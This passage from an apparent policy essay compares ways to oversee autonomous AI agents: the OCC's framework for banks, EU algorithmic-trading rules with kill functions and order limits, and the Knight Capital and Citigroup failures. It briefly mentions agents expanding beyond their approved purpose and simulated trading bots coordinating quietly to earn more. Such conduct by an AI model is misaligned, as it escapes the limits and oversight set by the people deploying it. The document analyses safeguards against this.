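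In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three supervisors, gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. It is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026) because the US government now uses that term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that most of it describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

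The OCC's framework improves on simple autonomy scales by considering consequences first. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* gives one of the framework's examples, in which a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The four illustrative tiers range from tools that use no sensitive data and are under full human control to partly or fully autonomous systems with a high impact on customers or finances. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that examiners should tailor their work to how much each use matters.

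It also addresses the limits of human review. A reviewer may need the time, information and authority to reject or halt an action, and oversight may suffer if approval requests arrive too quickly. Examiners may look for narrow permissions, limits on how fast an agent can act, automatic cut-outs and tested ways to compensate customers. They may also ask how a bank detects when an agent's use has expanded beyond its original purpose.

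Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that testing a system once may not be enough if updates, new prompts or a supplier's changes alter its behaviour. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that a supplier can add an agent to software the bank already uses without changing the contract. The bank generally stays accountable, even when its supplier depends on another company's model.

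This framework fits the growth argument better than the AI Act does, but a bank could ignore much of it without breaking a rule. Examiners still have influence because they can question a bank about weak controls under its existing duties. A retailer has no such examiner to question it about its refund bot.

Stricter rules would have drawbacks too. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another of the three supervisors, has asked how to distinguish unsafe adoption from a well-controlled experiment in its technology examinations, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. If examiners treated a trial with 20 customers like a launch to 20 million, banks would have less reason to start small.

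### Trading algorithms as a working precedent

Since January 2018, European financial firms have had to follow binding rules for software that acts faster than people can, under a directive called MiFID II. The rules cover trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement, so they can apply to RL bots as well as simple scripts. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out the detailed duties.

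Before using a trading algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market. Someone chosen by senior management must approve its release and every substantial update. The firm must release it cautiously, with limits on the number of securities it trades, the value and number of its orders, its positions and the exchanges it uses.

Once the algorithm is live, automatic controls must block orders that are too large or priced too far from the market. The trader in charge and an independent risk team monitor activity in real time, and their system must produce an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a *kill function* that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

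Each year the firm must assess and validate its algorithms and controls. The risk team writes a report on this, internal auditors examine it and senior management approves it. The firm also tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months.

These duties are a practical response to the first three premises. Approval covers updates, limits prevent a bot from gradually taking on more, and automatic blocks handle much of what people are too slow to do. An alert within five seconds is quick for the refund bot, which decides about one claim in that time. But a trading bot that sends 1,000 orders a second could send 5,000 before the first alert, so order limits protect the firm better than the alert does.

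Exchanges provide some protection against harms between bots because they must be able to pause trading when prices move sharply, whichever firms' algorithms caused the movement. This works across firms because all orders on an exchange pass through it. The simulated trading bots that earned more by trading timidly would not trigger a pause, because their strategy did not require prices to jump.

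Retraining is still a problem because the regulation gives no numerical test for a "substantial" update. A firm whose bot learns every night has to decide which changes need approval, and many small changes could add up unnoticed.

### Have the trading rules worked?

A loss in the United States shows why such rules need technical enforcement. In late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of eight servers. When the software went live on 1 August, old code on the eighth server began sending orders without recognising that earlier ones had been filled. The fault lasted about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

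A US rule requiring firms to control their market access had already been in force for a year. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but had not linked it to automatic controls. Knight's systems had sent 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alarms or acted on them.

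A faster stop could also have reduced Knight's loss, which averaged about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes. If staff had received an alert after five seconds and stopped the system a minute later, the loss at that rate would have been about $11 million. A kill function could not have reversed completed trades.

A British case gives more direct evidence about the European approach, which the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order.

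British regulators found that the bank had no hard block to reject the whole order. The trader had overridden a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The real-time monitoring team was too slow to escalate its alerts. Regulators fined the bank about £62 million in 2024.

The Citigroup case supports hard limits more than warnings that a person can dismiss. Automatic controls blocked more than half of the order, but the trader clicked past a list of warnings that hardly anyone would have read. The trader was able to cancel most of the remaining order because the algorithm was spreading its sales over the day. Still, the bank lacked an obvious safeguard despite being subject to detailed rules, and it was not fined until two years later.

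There is little evidence of how much harm the rules prevent overall. They took effect for all European firms on the same day, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. Firms also rarely publish the mistakes their controls stop. The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed the system in 2021 and found no fundamental problems, but it relied largely on the experience of regulators and firms and did not measure how many failures the rules had prevented.

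Other industries could copy trading's limits and kill function more easily than its other rules. Trading has standard orders, precise timestamps and exchanges that see every firm's activity, all of which are missing when a bot refunds a customer for a broken mug. A small shop also could not afford an independent risk team, but it could put a firm cap on daily payments, name someone who can stop the bot and require that person's approval for substantial updates.

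### The proposals and rules compared

The table lists the four premises of the growth argument as expiring approval (1), growing authority (2), overloaded review (3) and harm between bots (4).

| Proposal or rule | Gaps it helps to close | Gaps it leaves | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on highly capable long-term planning agents | Expiring approval, where tests cannot be trusted | All four for the bots that remain legal | Developers, and people who would have benefited from the agents |
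| Ban on fully autonomous agents | Growing authority, if people set firm limits | Overloaded review, which may get worse; harm between bots | Companies that need more staff to approve actions |
| Oversight matched to autonomy, as in Singapore's framework | Overloaded review, by directing attention to the bots that act alone | Growing authority within a level; harm between low-level bots | Deploying companies |
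| Identifiers, registers and logs | Growing authority and harm between bots, by showing who did what | Expiring approval and overloaded review, since someone must still judge the records | Deployers and tool suppliers; people whose data is logged |
| Final authority for providers | Expiring approval, when a model update is dangerous | Growing authority and overloaded review inside the deploying company | Providers, and deployers that lose some control |
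| Final authority for deployers | Growing authority, if the company enforces its limits | Expiring approval after unannounced model changes; harm to outsiders | Deployers, and outsiders if deployers neglect them |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Expiring approval and overloaded review, for listed uses | Most uses outside the list; harm between bots | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
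| US bank guidance and OCC framework | All four in part, if banks follow them | All four where banks do not, since neither sets new binding rules | Banks, and indirectly their suppliers |
| European algorithmic-trading rules | Expiring approval, growing authority and overloaded review; sudden price swings between bots | Gradual changes below the "substantial" threshold; quiet coordination; completed trades | Trading firms and exchanges |
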